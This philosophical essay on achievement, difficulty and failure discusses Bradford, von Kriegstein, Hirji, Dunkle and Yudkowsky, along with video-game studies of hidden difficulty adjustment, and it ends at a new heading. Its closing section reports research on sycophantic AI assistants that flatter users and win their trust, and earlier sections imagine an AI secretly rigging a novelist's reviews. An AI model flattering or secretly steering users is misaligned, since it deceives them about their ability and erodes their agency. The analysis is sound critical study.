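The philosopher Gwen Bradford explains the value of difficulty through effort. Climbing Everest is an achievement. Riding a helicopter to the top ends in the same place but isn't an achievement, because it demands so little of the passenger. In *Failure*, Bradford adds that flying the helicopter there would be an achievement, since the weather makes it extremely hard and only one pilot had managed it when she wrote.

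But difficulty alone doesn't make something an achievement. Bradford imagines Charlie, who has never played golf, taking a wild swing while facing the wrong way. A bird catches the ball and drops it into the hole. Charlie hasn't achieved a hole-in-one, because he didn't bring it about competently, which means roughly that he didn't know what he was doing. *Review of Gwen Bradford* (Von Kriegstein, 2016) gives the fuller account from her book *Achievement*, in which a person causes something competently when she has enough justified true beliefs about how her actions cause it. Beliefs that cover more of the causal chain count for more, and building a robot takes more such beliefs than tying a shoe.

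Someone can succeed through competence and still have had some luck. Mould got into a petri dish by chance, but turning it into penicillin took long and deliberate work.

Bradford is a perfectionist, so she looks for the human capacities that an achievement exercises. She thinks that making an effort exercises the will and acting competently exercises reason. An achievement uses both in one process, and she argues that this unity gives it more value than the two would have separately. Someone who hauls stones all morning and solves an easy puzzle after lunch has used her will and her reason in separate activities.

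Bradford measures difficulty by effort and Hurka by complexity, so they sometimes disagree about what is difficult. Examples include talking in one's native language, which is complex but takes little effort, and holding a heavy rock overhead for two minutes, which takes great effort but is simple. Bradford counts only intense effort, because otherwise watching a mindless television programme could be more difficult than running a marathon if the programme went on long enough.

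Bradford's claim about the will is the weakest part of her account. A perfectionist could agree that the will is a central human capacity but think that people use it well when they choose well, however little effort that takes. Von Kriegstein also asks what Bradford would say about people so absorbed in a task that they work extremely hard without forcing themselves. If effort means overcoming inner resistance, they make hardly any, yet a writer may do her best work in that state.

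### Mastery that looks effortless

The violinist Jascha Heifetz could play Paganini's very difficult caprices without effort, so playing them was not an achievement for him on Bradford's account. She replies that the performance is still an achievement by the standards of talented violinists in general, and that he may have achieved something by training for it. Von Kriegstein (2019), in *On Being Difficult*, objects that only Heifetz gave the performance, so if it was an achievement, it must have been his. Hirji (2018), in *Not Always Worth the Effort*, answers the point about training with the example of a violinist who practises a piece for months and then injures his wrist before the concert. He has achieved less than he would have by playing, so the performance must add something to what the training achieved.

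Hirji thinks the ease of Heifetz's playing can be part of his achievement, because it shows how fully he has mastered his skill. On her account, an achievement is something a person competently causes while testing the limit of one of their central capacities. These might include creativity, physical ability and reason as well as the will. Heifetz's playing is then a great musical achievement, even though it tests his will very little.

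Von Kriegstein accepts effort as one kind of difficulty but adds a second, the chance that an average adult would fail. He imagines a dying boy who asks his father to chop down a tree and build a bonfire from it, and his mother to hit two home runs in her softball game. The father's task takes more effort, but he knows how to do it. The mother would be playing as hard as she could anyway, and she may well miss. If both parents let the boy down, only the mother can plausibly give difficulty as her excuse. Effort also doesn't explain why judges rate some Olympic dives as more difficult than others, since the harder dives don't always take more exertion or concentration.

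Von Kriegstein distinguishes two kinds of difficulty, so he can explain why Lionel Messi achieves more at football than an amateur who tries just as hard. But he has to decide which advantages to ignore when judging difficulty. A rich teenager who buys an expensive car does something the average person couldn't, yet it isn't difficult. Von Kriegstein suggests that talent lets people do more difficult things, while money makes the same things less difficult, but he leaves the details open.

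In *The Competition Account of Achievement-Value*, Dunkle (2019) measures achievement only by how much effort other people would need to match the result. He imagines a novelist, Sofía, who writes her most acclaimed book in two easy months. He counts the book as a great achievement because the average novelist would have to work much harder to write anything as good.

The guitarist Django Reinhardt looks like a counterexample, because an injury left him unable to use two fingers on the fretboard, which seems to make what he did more impressive. Dunkle replies that Reinhardt's music deserves the same credit as equally good music by anyone else. Relearning the guitar, on Dunkle's view, was a separate achievement that makes sense to compare only with similar struggles.

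Dunkle's measure oddly implies that if other novelists had been more gifted, Sofía's book would have been a lesser achievement and her life would have gone less well, even if she had never met them or read their work. A measure that depends only on the person herself has the opposite problem. Hurka (2021), in *How Much Are Games Like Art?*, criticises the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen for valuing the experience of acting at the limit of one's abilities. A novice on an easy climb can be at her limit just as an expert can on a hard one, so it is unclear why the novice should bother to improve. The same objection applies to Bradford's measure, and to Hirji's if it doesn't depend on how high the limit is.

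These philosophers are partly answering different questions. People admire Messi for doing what hardly anyone else can do, but that doesn't settle how much an achievement adds to the achiever's own life, a question Hirji explicitly leaves open. For the woman with the novel, whether the book stretches her seems more relevant than whether it would have stretched someone else. A modest first novel may add a great deal to her life, even if a professional could have written it in a month.

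### Pointless hardship

If difficulty is good in itself, people seem to have a reason to make everything harder. Dunkle gives the example of a writer who injects himself with capsaicin, the substance that makes chillies burn, before starting an essay. Bradford replies that there is more to a good life than achievement, and that the pain would probably make him write less competently. But some people could write just as well in pain, and her account still implies that the injection would make their essays greater achievements.

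Dunkle avoids this result because other essayists don't inject themselves, so the pain has no effect on how much effort they would need. If most of them did, the pain would count. He accepts this and compares it to baseball, where arbitrary rules that everyone follows make hitting a double an achievement.

Bradford is willing to count hardship from outside the task, and one of her examples shows why. Smith and Jones write equally good novels. Smith has the usual frustrations, but Jones loses his wife, house and dog, struggles with his mental health and finds the writing agonising. Bradford thinks Jones has achieved more. Many people would agree, but they may be admiring his perseverance rather than his writing.

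Hirji separates the two with an example adapted from Virginia Woolf. William and Judith are equally gifted poets in Elizabethan England. William gets an education and time to write, and produces masterpieces. Judith's family keep her busy with chores and marry her off against her will, and she writes middling sonnets on scraps of paper. If Judith has to try harder, Bradford's account implies that the essential part of her achievement, the part that comes from effort and competence, is worth more than William's, and more than it would have been if she had had his opportunities. Bradford can point out that William's poems have other value, and that it is remarkable for Judith to have written anything, but this doesn't explain what she has lost. Hirji says that William's difficulties are mostly part of writing poetry, while Judith's mostly keep her from it. Judith achieves a great deal through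 force of will, but she never finds out how well she could write.

This gives an AI coach a rough test for which difficulties to leave to the person. Working out why a novel's ending feels false is part of writing the novel, but recovering a lost file is not. An assistant that restores the file doesn't diminish the writer's achievement, and she can spend the time on the ending. The test is harder to apply to spelling or research, which some novelists consider part of the craft and others a chore.

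Games complicate the test because their obstacles are unnecessary by definition. But a golfer accepts the rules for the sake of the game, and Judith didn't take on her chores for the sake of poetry. The writer with capsaicin under his skin did choose his obstacle, and he could call it a game. If so, he is showing how well he tolerates pain, which doesn't make him better at writing essays.

### Play, freedom and the feeling of accomplishment

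In the other half of the 2006 debate, Tasioulas argues that play, not achievement, is the main good in games. His examples, as described by Ridge (2021) in *Games and the Good Life*, include a pensioner's weekly bingo, children playing blind man's buff and factory workers kicking a ball about at lunch. These people aren't trying to achieve much, and it would be strange to say they are therefore playing badly. Tasioulas suspects that Hurka's defence of games relies on a work ethic.

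Tasioulas also doubts that difficulty is good on its own. His example is Joe, who, much like Rawls's mathematician, spends his life counting the grass on people's lawns, but under stricter rules. Joe counts by hand for twelve hours a day, fasts every other day, and has to remember every total at the end of the year. He becomes ten times as good at it as an amateur and finds it fulfilling, but gets little pleasure from it. Tasioulas sees almost no value in this. If Joe instead did it for fun with friends for a few days a year, his skill would start to look like an achievement. On this view, overcoming a difficulty is valuable only when the activity is already worthwhile for some other reason, and in games that reason is usually play.

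Joe is a strong counterexample to the claim that any difficult activity is good, especially because he has chosen his task and does it well. Hurka could say that counting is too repetitive to be worth much, but Joe's feats of memory are harder to dismiss. Ridge takes a middle position, in which play sometimes explains why an achievement in a game is valuable and achievement sometimes improves the play. This fits the range of games better than either extreme. Bingo offers little except play, while a chess player may care about a difficult win even when she isn't having much fun.

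Gingerich (2018), in *Freedom and the Value of Games*, argues that games are also valuable because they let players experience freedom. In *The Quiet Year*, players draw a map and tell the story of a community after a catastrophe, and they decide for themselves what to aim at. Most people would find it easier than chess, but it gives them more freedom, and Gingerich thinks it is more valuable in that respect. He also values games' low stakes, which let people make decisions without worrying that a mistake will do much damage. On this view, difficulty is one of several things that can make an activity worthwhile, and an easy activity can be worthwhile too.

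Hedonists go further and say that people value only the feeling of accomplishment. Bradford replies that worthwhile achievements don't always bring more pleasure than pain, and that hedonism gives no way to distinguish a real achievement from the experience of one. Hedonists can accept both points. If an achievement brings more pain than pleasure, they will say it wasn't worthwhile unless it helped someone else. And the surveys about the experience machine make it harder to assume that nearly everyone cares whether an achievement is real or just a convincing experience.

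The feeling of pride itself is a bigger problem for hedonists. Hirji points out that a trained violinist takes no special pride in playing a beginner's tune perfectly, but may be very proud of playing a complex piece. He is proud because he thinks he has done something worthwhile. If the hedonist is right, the piece is worth nothing to him apart from such feelings, so his pride rests on a mistake. That could be true, since people may have learned to feel proud of difficult things because those things were often useful, as Silverstein's account of desire would suggest. But hedonists then need an argument that most achievers are wrong about why their achievements are good for them.

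### What is bad about failing

The chance of failing, actual failure and the harm that failure does are different things. A climber on a rope may be likely to fall off a route she has tried for months. If she falls, she has failed, but the rope keeps her from getting hurt. A novelist who wrongly believes that readers hated her book can be as miserable as if they had. An AI could therefore comfort a novelist after a rejection, or make sure she can still pay her rent, without making rejection any less likely.

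Bradford argues that failure is bad in itself, as well as for the harm it causes, which is all a hedonist would count as bad. She first uses two examples to rule out the idea that failure is bad because of what it produces. In one, a company tests a cure for baldness that has no effect on anyone who takes it, so the trial fails without doing any damage. In the other, a partly fictional version of the invention of the telephone, Alexander Graham Bell tries to make a hearing aid and fails, but the result is wonderful.

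Perfectionists have trouble explaining why anything is bad in itself. If exercising a capacity is good, the worst a person can do is not exercise it, and that is only the absence of something good. Bradford answers that capacities have purposes, and that the purpose of reasoning about the world is knowledge. Someone who weighs the evidence and reaches no conclusion has missed out on knowledge, but someone who weighs it just as carefully and ends up with a false belief has the opposite of what reasoning is for. Bradford calls this "malfillment" and thinks it is bad in itself.

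The purpose of practical reasoning, which is about what to do, is to attain ends. To find its equivalent of a false belief, Bradford looks at ends of the form "this rather than that". In her marathon example, Frida is an elite runner who wants to place rather than do any worse, and Georgia wants to run at least as fast as last year rather than slower. If Frida comes seventh, she fails, but if Georgia comes 564th and beats last year's time by a minute, she succeeds. If a tornado stops the race just after the start, neither gets what she wanted or what she was trying to avoid. For Bradford, both have then merely missed out on success, because a runner fails only if she gets what she was trying to avoid.

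A critic can say that trying to avoid a bad result is just trying to get one that isn't bad, so failure is only a missing good. Bradford answers that people can be set against an outcome, which is different from wanting its absence, much as aversion is different from desire. She finds this distinction in the medieval philosopher Duns Scotus and supports it mainly by introspection. Her account explains why coming seventh in a race feels different from having the race cancelled. It is less clear that the difference makes Frida's life worse apart from how she feels about it. That claim depends on the perfectionist idea that it is bad for people when their capacities fail to achieve their purpose, which non-perfectionists have little reason to accept.

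Since failure depends on a person's own goals, people could avoid it by aiming lower. If the woman only wanted to fill three hundred pages, bad reviews wouldn't make her a failure. But on Bradford's account she wouldn't have achieved any more, because achievement isn't measured by goals. Hirji similarly argues that Judith would still have missed something important if she had never hoped to write well and had been pleased with her middling sonnets.

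A failed attempt can even be an achievement. If the woman works hard and competently on a novel that nobody wants to publish, it is good that she has exercised her will and her reason, but bad that she has ended up with what she was trying to avoid. Whether the attempt was good overall depends on how much each part counts. Bradford describes several ways of weighing them, which the made-up numbers below illustrate. A competent effort is worth 10 in every row except the second, where it is worth 3. Success brings the total to 13, and failure subtracts as much as success would have added.

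| How effort and outcome count | Success | Neither success nor failure | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effort matters most | 13 | 10 | 7 |
| The outcome matters most | 13 | 3 | −7 |
| Effort counts only if it succeeds | 13 | 0 | −3 |
| Failure makes the effort itself bad | 13 | 0 | −13 |

Bradford leans towards the first row but says none of her arguments is close to decisive. The last row is the hardest to believe, because it implies that failing at a book after ten years of work is worse than failing after a weekend, purely because of the extra effort. People do sometimes say they wasted those years, but they may be thinking of what else they could have done with the time. If the first row is right, policy D can be good for the woman even if the book fails, as long as the disappointment and the cost aren't too great. If any of the other three is right, an AI that expects her to fail has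 a reason to warn her before she starts.

Bradford thinks a failure is worse when the person cares more about the goal, or when other plans depend on it. A runner who misses the qualifying time for the Boston Marathon, for example, also loses the chance to run it. Coming close can make a failure better or worse. Al Gore's loss of the 2000 US presidential election by 537 votes seems worse than a heavy defeat, but a cyclist who crashes at the start has usually failed more badly than one who finishes fourth. Bradford's explanation is that some people want above all to avoid a near miss, while others would be glad to have come close.

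### Whether achievement needs a chance of failure

Bradford's definition of achievement requires effort and competence but not a chance of failing. In an example from the philosopher Dana Nelkin, which von Kriegstein discusses, Drew finds it very hard to refuse another drink, but she has so much willpower that the odds are 99 to 1 that she will walk away. Her refusal seems to be an achievement even though she was almost certain to manage it. Heifetz was just as unlikely to fail at the caprices. Von Kriegstein does measure one kind of difficulty by the chance of failure, but this is the chance that an average adult would fail.

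A real risk can still make an achievement greater. Dunkle imagines Jesuina, who looks for sunken treasure in a part of the Pacific too large to search in a lifetime. She plans the search with the best available methods and finds the treasure. The odds against her are part of what makes her success so impressive. A lottery winner beats much longer odds but achieves nothing, because she did nothing competent to bring about the win.

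The reason the risk of failure falls also matters. If the treasure had been in a small bay, Jesuina would have been more likely to find it, but finding it would have been less of an achievement. Getting better at reading currents and old shipping records would also have improved her chances, but it need not have made the achievement any smaller. Similarly, an AI can make the woman less likely to fail by teaching her how to plot a novel, which makes her a better writer, or by drafting the chapters she finds hardest, which leaves her less to do.

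Some people also want the risk for its own sake. Hurka says that professional golfers relish being in contention late in a major tournament, and that many amateurs bet on their games to raise the stakes. A short putt is harder to make under pressure, so a golfer who wants to test her nerve needs something to lose. But Gingerich's players value games because little is at stake, and the woman may find it easier to write a daring book if a bad one won't do her much harm.

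But difficulty and risk are hard to separate for anyone working near the limit of her ability. Heifetz could play the caprices almost without risk because they were well within his ability. Someone writing her first novel can't be sure it will be good, however hard she tries. The AI could guarantee its success only by writing part of it for her, or by arranging for people to praise it whether or not it was good.

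## Challenges rigged so that people win

An AI can leave all the work to a person and still guarantee her success by rigging the result. In his essay on the value of challenge, Yudkowsky considers a race that someone runs with her own skill and willpower. He thinks it matters that her rivals are real and that she really could lose. He would be troubled if an outside process looked at the possible results and chose the one in which she wins. Physical determinism doesn't trouble him, even though it would mean that earlier events had already settled the result of every race.

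Luck can also keep a win from being an achievement. In *Achievements, Luck and Value* (2010), the philosopher Duncan Pritchard describes a sprinter who is the slowest in the field and wins because all the others pull up injured. If an AI had secretly slowed the others down, her win would be no more of an achievement, and she could also complain that someone else had decided the result. Yudkowsky examines this complaint through a case about money, where the help a person received can be counted.

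### The $250 gift

In *Free to Optimize*, Yudkowsky imagines an extremely powerful AI that predicts a man will earn $999,750 if it leaves him alone. The AI's goal is for him to have at least $1,000,000, so it gives him $250, and he earns the rest as he would have anyway.

Yudkowsky gives two views of how far the man has lived by his own strength. Measured by contribution, he did almost all of it himself, since he made 99.975 per cent of the money and the AI made 0.025 per cent. The other view is about who controlled the outcome. The AI would have given him the whole $1,000,000 if he had done nothing, so his belief that he was shaping his own future was an illusion.

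Another AI gives him $1,000,000 outright and leaves him to earn whatever he can on top. He finishes with $1,999,750. This gift is four thousand times as large, but on the steering view the AI has interfered less with his life. The table shows why, with some made-up earnings for comparison.

| What he earns | Total if the AI tops him up to $1,000,000 | Total if the AI gives him $1,000,000 outright |
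|---|---|---|
| $0 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| $500,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,500,000 |
| $999,750 | $1,000,000 | $1,999,750 |
| $1,200,000 | $1,200,000 | $2,200,000 |

If he earns *e* dollars, the first AI leaves him with *e* or 1,000,000, whichever is larger, and the second leaves him with 1,000,000 + *e*. Until he passes the million, an extra dollar of earnings adds nothing to his total under the first AI and a full dollar under the second. An outcome counterfactually depends on a choice if a different choice would have led to a different outcome. By that definition, his wealth still depends on his work under the second AI, even though its gift is larger, while the first AI's smaller gift removes that dependence for earnings below a million.

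Someone who holds the contribution view will object that the first AI hands over $250 and leaves. If the man then stopped working, he would have only $250, not a million, so his wealth does depend on his work. The disagreement is about what to hold fixed when imagining that he stops working. The objector holds the gift fixed at $250, while a supporter of the steering view holds the AI's policy fixed, so the gift changes with what the AI would have predicted.

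Yudkowsky connects this to Newcomb's problem, a puzzle in which a reliable predictor offers someone two boxes. One holds $1,000, and the other holds $1,000,000, but only if the predictor foresaw that she would leave the $1,000 behind. People who leave it behind reason that the predictor's earlier action depends on their present decision, and the steering view applies the same reasoning to the $250. The puzzle arises only because the gift comes before the work. If the AI waited until the end of the man's career and then made up any shortfall, he would lose no money by stopping work early, and both views would imply that his first million didn't depend on him.

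A harder objection concerns the AI's reasons. Suppose the second AI gave the man $1,000,000 because it had calculated that this would leave him with exactly $1,999,750, the total it was aiming for. The gift, the work and the result are the same as before, but on the steering view he is now worse off. Yudkowsky's objector calls this scary, because an AI trying to help people would have to satisfy preferences about how it makes decisions as well as what it does. The reply is that people sometimes do care how a result comes about. Someone trying to cure cancer shouldn't mind if another person cures it first, but a man who wants to make his own fortune is entitled to care how he gets it.

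A commenter on the essay suggested a simpler test, which is to ask what the AI would have done if the man had worked more or less, and whether his final wealth would have changed in proportion. An AI aiming for exactly $1,999,750 fails because it would have given him more if he had been lazier, while an AI that gives everyone a flat million passes. This test is easier to defend than one that examines the AI's reasoning. It is also easier to apply to a real system, because engineers can run the system on different inputs and see what it does.

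The large gift could also discourage effort. Yudkowsky worries that people will stop using their own strength if they believe help is reliable enough, and he gives the example of children with a hundred million dollars in a trust fund. Their choices still affect how much money they have, but they may see little reason to make an effort. A man who knows about the first AI has even less reason to earn his first million, since he is like someone whose benefits fall by a dollar for every dollar he earns. If he doesn't know, he will work as hard as ever, so secrecy would help an AI keep him industrious while also making him rich. Yudkowsky considers this sort of lie and rejects it because he wants to steer his own life, not merely believe that he does. He would prefer a world with improved but stable rules to a helper that adapts to each person.

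### Four complaints about a rigged challenge

Under Policy C, the AI secretly arranges good reviews for the woman's novel. She has several grounds for complaint. The AI deceives her about what readers think and leaves her with false information about her ability. The reviews no longer depend on what she writes, and if the book is bad, she gets credit she hasn't earned.

These complaints usually arise together but can also arise separately. The table applies them to four other cases, assuming that the child believes her father is trying to win, the performer knows about the net, and the guarantor never has to act.

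| Case | Deception | Loss of counterfactual dependence | Unearned credit | False information about ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosed handicap | No | No | No | No |
| Parent who loses on purpose | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Safety net under a trapeze | No | Only for death or injury | No | No |
| Hidden guarantor | Yes | Yes, for the bare result | No | No |

In the video game *Ultimate Chicken Horse*, players can agree to give the weaker player a disclosed handicap, such as 10 per cent more points for each successful run. *The Trick is to Stay Behind?* (Gonçalves, Barros and colleagues, 2024) uses the game to illustrate how players can set the balance themselves. The weaker player still has to complete her runs and can still lose. If she wins by a few points, both players know that the bonus may have made the difference, so she won't overrate herself, though a stranger who sees only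 the final score might overrate her.

A father who leaves his queen undefended every time he plays chess with his eight-year-old gives her grounds for all four complaints. Hassan (2015), in *Gwen Bradford, Achievement*, discusses a sports team that benefits from its opponents' mistakes. Taking advantage of an occasional mistake requires skill, but people will be less inclined to praise the team if its opponents blunder so constantly that it barely has to play. The father could instead make one plausible mistake per game and leave his daughter to find it. He would still be deceiving her, but whether she won would depend on her again. Or he could remove his queen before the game, which would give her a fair chance without deception.

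Parents can reasonably lose to a child on purpose, because a child who loses every game may stop playing before she gets any good. The deception ends when she joins the school chess club and finds out how well she plays, and by then she may like chess enough to put up with losing. If a superintelligence arranged for an adult to win everything, the deception could go on indefinitely, because there would be no club outside its control where the adult could find out.

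A trapeze artist's net, like a climber's rope, reduces the harm from a fall without making a fall less likely. If the net were hidden from her, she would be deceived only about the danger. She could object that she had wanted to risk her life and show her nerve, as some golfers want to putt for money, but she would still have made the catch herself.

### The guarantor who never had to act

Suppose the AI secretly plans to intervene if the novelist's book goes badly. It would improve the weak chapters while she sleeps and arrange for critics to admire the result. But she writes a good book and honest critics like it, so the AI never does anything. It isn't obvious that she has lost anything.

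Pritchard's account of luck suggests that the novelist hasn't lost an achievement. He describes an archer whose arrow is blown off course by one gust of wind and back on course by another. Hitting the target is then no achievement, because luck intervened between the archer's skill and his success. In another case, the archer happens to pick the only target in the row without a hidden forcefield that repels arrows. He could easily have failed, but nothing interfered with his shot, so hitting the target is an achievement. The guarantor's hidden help never reached the novelist's work either, so her achievement should also stand.

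Von Kriegstein (2019), in *Succeeding Competently*, reaches the same result with a different account. He rejects Bradford's account of competent causation because learning how an engine works doesn't make someone better at driving to the shops. He proposes instead that a success is an achievement only if the person's actions made it likely and she chose them for that reason. To test whether her actions made success likely, he holds them fixed and considers how else things might easily have gone. If she would still have succeeded in most of those situations, her success wasn't luck. The novelist passes this test because a good book would have found admirers in most of them with or without the AI.

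Von Kriegstein adds a condition to deal with people like Felix, who founds an online dating business to become a millionaire by 24. Generals who have been planning a coup for years seize power and shut down the internet, then compensate the owners of successful online businesses, as they had always intended. Felix gets his million. His actions made this likely from the start, but it doesn't look like his achievement. According to von Kriegstein, this is because Felix would no longer have been justified in thinking his plan was a good one if he had foreseen the coup. The novelist's case is different, because finding out about the guarantor would have given her no reason to think writing well was a bad plan. If the AI had rewritten her chapters, she would be much more like Felix.

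On the steering view, however, it makes no difference that the AI never acted. The novelist would have had a successful book under her name whatever she did, so its success didn't depend on her. This conflicts with von Kriegstein's result because he keeps her actions fixed and varies the circumstances, while the steering view keeps the AI's policy fixed and varies her actions. His informal summary blurs the difference, since it requires her actions to *increase* the likelihood of success. A perfect guarantor already makes success certain, so by that wording she has achieved nothing.

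The more exact version of his condition is easier to believe. It would be strange if an AI could cancel somebody's achievement just by deciding to help her, without changing anything in her life, and then restore it by changing its mind. But on the steering view, the novelist has still lost control over whether a book with her name on it succeeds. Von Kriegstein points out, however, that people often build part of the process into their goals. A mountaineer wants to climb to the summit, not just to be there. If the novelist's goal was to write a successful book herself, that still depended on her. The AI couldn't have guaranteed it, because if it had stepped in, she wouldn't have done it herself.

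This may not matter much to her for one book, but it matters more if the AI guarantees everything she does. Suppose she takes on twenty projects in her life and has an 80 per cent chance of succeeding at each without help. The chance that the AI never has to act is 0.8 to the twentieth power, or about 1 per cent. So some of her successes almost certainly aren't her own, and she can't tell which. If she ever discovers the arrangement, she will have reason to doubt all of them.

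### Secret help in video games

Game designers have secretly helped players for years, so there is some evidence about how people respond to it. Many games use dynamic difficulty adjustment, which makes the game easier or harder depending on how well someone is playing. Racing games, for example, often give more speed or better power-ups to drivers who fall behind. In *Target Assistance for Subtly Balancing Competitive Play*, Bateman, Mandryk and colleagues (2011) compared three ways of helping weaker players aim: a cursor that covers a larger area, targets that attract the cursor, and targets that the cursor sticks to. They wanted the help to be subtle because obvious help can change the nature of a game.

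Denisova and Cairns (2015), in *Adaptation in Digital Games*, chose an adjustment that players would be unlikely to notice. Their 42 volunteers had 90 seconds to score at least 300 points by shooting zombie toys. The on-screen clock was accurate for 20 of them. For the other 22, the program checked the score four times during the game and ran the clock 1.4 times faster if the player was doing well, or slowed it by the same factor if the player was doing badly. The 90 seconds shown on the clock could therefore last from 72 to 108 seconds.

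Nobody reported noticing the adjustment. The players with the adjusted clock averaged 121.05 out of 155 on a questionnaire about immersion, compared with 113.50 for the others. The questionnaire measures how involved and in control players feel and how far they lose track of their surroundings. If immersion is a fair guide to enjoyment, the experiment supports the idea that people can enjoy help they don't know about.

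But the adjusted clock made the game harder for some players rather than simply letting everyone win. Nine of the 22 had less time than the clock showed because they were playing well, and they were about as immersed as the ten who had more. Players could still miss the target, and one with the adjusted clock scored only 258. Judged against the four complaints, the adjusted clock deceived people and misinformed them about their ability, but their scores still depended largely on how they played. The benefit may have come from a challenge that suited them better, although the two groups rated the game as similarly challenging.

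Players could be considerably misinformed about how well they did. Suppose one player scores 360 points in the full 108 seconds and another scores 420 in 72, which is close to the averages for the players with more and less time. At the same pace, they would have scored 300 and 525 in a true 90 seconds. The weaker player thinks she has comfortably beaten the target when she has only just reached it, and the stronger player doesn't know how good she is. This hardly matters in a game about zombie toys, but if an AI tutor adjusted an exam in the same way, both students might make bad decisions about what to study next.

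Players might enjoy help only if they don't know about it. Denisova and Cairns (2019), in *Player Experience and Deceptive Expectations of Difficulty Adaptation in Digital Games*, tested this with 120 people playing the same game. Half had the adjusted clock and half an accurate one. Within each half, the researchers told a third of the players nothing, a third that the clock would adapt to their performance, and a third how it would adapt. So two thirds of the players with an accurate clock were told to expect help that didn't exist.

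Players who got the full explanation of the adjustment were more immersed than players who were told nothing, whether or not their clock was really adjusting. Denisova and Cairns had predicted that knowing more would make players less immersed. The real adjustment also increased immersion, and knowing about it didn't reduce the benefit. In a second experiment, 60 people played a Halloween game for two ten-minute sessions. The game adjusted their character's health and strength, and how easily monsters could detect her, based on how many sweets they had collected and how often the character had died. The results were similar, and the effect of telling players about the adjustment hadn't faded after twenty minutes.

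An earlier experiment by the same researchers, described in Inverse's *Study Finds Gamers Can't Tell Adaptive AI From the Placebo Effect*, suggested that belief alone could improve a game. Twenty-one newcomers to the survival game *Don't Starve* played it twice, and felt more immersed when they wrongly believed an AI was adapting the difficulty. According to Inverse, they heard about the supposed AI before their second game, so practice could explain some of the improvement. Practice doesn't explain the later results, though, because those compared separate groups of players.

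These experiments weaken the usual excuse for keeping help secret, which is that secrecy protects players' enjoyment. If players enjoy a game at least as much when they know about the help, designers who hide it are deceiving them without any benefit to their enjoyment. The placebo results also show that a false promise of help increased players' immersion, so immersion is poor evidence of whether a game is really helping them.

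Being open about help is harder when people play against each other, because helping one player puts another at a disadvantage. *How Disclosing Skill Assistance Affects Play Experience in a Multiplayer First-Person Shooter Game* (2016), by Depping and colleagues, studies this problem. A review by Gonçalves and colleagues counts it among several studies suggesting that openness may do no harm and can make a game seem fairer, since everyone can adapt to the help. But the review also cites studies in which weaker players who knew they were getting help had lower self-esteem, less sense of achievement or less motivation. An AI designer who wanted to spare players these feelings would have a better excuse for secrecy than one who wanted to make the game more immersive, though some of the pride that secrecy protects may be pride in something the player didn't do.

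Players tend to want to know when they are being helped. In *Crowd-Pleaser*, Baldwin, Johnson and Wyeth (2016) surveyed and interviewed people about hypothetical kinds of help in multiplayer games. According to Gonçalves and colleagues' summary, participants stressed having control over the help, benefiting from it personally, and being aware of it. Gonçalves and colleagues then had eight pairs of players try seven balancing mechanisms in a competitive game. The players preferred help whose effect depended on skill, because it preserved their sense of achievement. They could also enjoy help that didn't depend on skill, if it gave them a chance to catch up without guaranteeing a win. Eight pairs is a small sample, but their preferences fit the steering view well, since they accepted help in reaching a position from which they could win but didn't want the help to decide the result.

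Other results are less favourable to hidden help. *Performance-Based Dynamic Difficulty Adjustment and Player Experience in a 2D Digital Game* reports that earlier research linked adjustment to better performance but gave mixed results on enjoyment. Lusty's student dissertation, *Assistance in Games* (2026), compared versions of a 3D platform game with no help, visible help and invisible help. There, by contrast, invisible help improved players' experience and their view of their own skill while preserving the sense of challenge. But if the players hadn't become more skilful, their higher opinion of their skill was mistaken, and a designer shouldn't count it as a benefit without considering how they will act on it.

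Finding out about help afterwards may also feel very different from hearing about it in advance. Someone who knows beforehand can decide how much pride to take in a win, while someone who finds out later loses some of the pride they already felt. In the 2015 experiment, the players filled in the immersion questionnaire before the researchers explained the clock, so their answers describe how the game felt before they knew how the clock worked. Denisova and Cairns warned that players who gradually noticed such adjustments might feel short-changed. In the 2019 experiments, players who had heard about the help beforehand generally approved of it in single-player games, but some had reservations about using it in multiplayer ones. These responses don't show how someone would react to learning that a year of hard-won victories had been adjusted in their favour.

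A hedonist can accept all this and still defend secret help when players never find out. As with the experience machine, her opponents can agree that the players enjoyed themselves but think the enjoyment is worth less because it depends on a false belief.

### Flattery as a rigged verdict

An AI assistant can rig a challenge just by telling people that they have done well, without controlling critics or clocks. Researchers call an assistant sycophantic if it flatters its users or agrees with them too readily. If the novelist shows each chapter to such an assistant, she still writes every word herself, but the assistant would praise the chapters whether or not they were good.

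Even deserved praise is useless to a writer if she would have received it anyway. Suppose she thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that a chapter is good. If an honest reader praises 80 per cent of good chapters and 20 per cent of bad ones, that reader's praise should make her 80 per cent confident. A flatterer praises everything, so its praise should leave her at 50 per cent. If she mistakes the flatterer for an honest reader, she will be too confident about every chapter, including the ones that need rewriting. If she realises that it praises everything, she won't be able to believe its praise even when she writes something wonderful. The numbers are invented, but the same thing happens whenever praise doesn't depend on quality.

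The best evidence of how flattery affects people's behaviour comes from personal conflicts. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng et al., 2025) compared people who got advice about a conflict from a sycophantic AI with people who got it from a non-sycophantic one. The first group was less willing to take steps to repair the conflict. Yet in two separate studies, people trusted the sycophantic AI more, rated its answers as better, and said they were more likely to use it again. The paper concludes that anyone can be susceptible, not only people who are vulnerable or know little about technology.

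To find out why, Cheng and colleagues examined the assistants' answers. The sycophantic answers were less likely to mention the other person in the conflict or consider that person's perspective, which may have encouraged users to think only about themselves. The researchers call this analysis exploratory, and it does not prove that the difference between the answers caused the change in the users. It does suggest that flattery can mislead people by leaving things out, even if every sentence is true.

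People can handle a quarrel well or badly, so it is a kind of challenge, though not in quite the same sense as writing a novel. Someone who asks for advice about one is often also asking whether she was in the right, and the sycophantic AI gave her a favourable verdict she may not have earned. Unlike the zombie game, this affects somebody else, because the friend or relative who might have received an apology doesn't get one. The study measured what people were willing to do and whether they expected to return, not how many friendships ended or how many users came back. We can infer only by analogy that the novelist would be less willing to revise a chapter after an AI had told her it was excellent.

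If users give higher ratings to an assistant that flatters them, a company that uses those ratings to improve its assistant will build a flatterer, even if nobody there decided to deceive them. Users can't easily correct this through their ratings, because the flattery also increases their trust. Pritchard describes a man who appears successful at work only because other people cover for his inadequacies. He never finds out, so his life feels exactly like that of someone who is good at his job, and he would probably give his colleagues top ratings if asked.

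The novelist might still want some flattery. The day after a rejection, she could ask the assistant to tell her only what is good about her chapter. This encouragement would be like a disclosed handicap in a game, because she would know the praise was one-sided and could allow for it. When she felt better, she could ask for the rest of its opinion, as long as the assistant could give her a bad review.

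## How challenge and failure affect happiness

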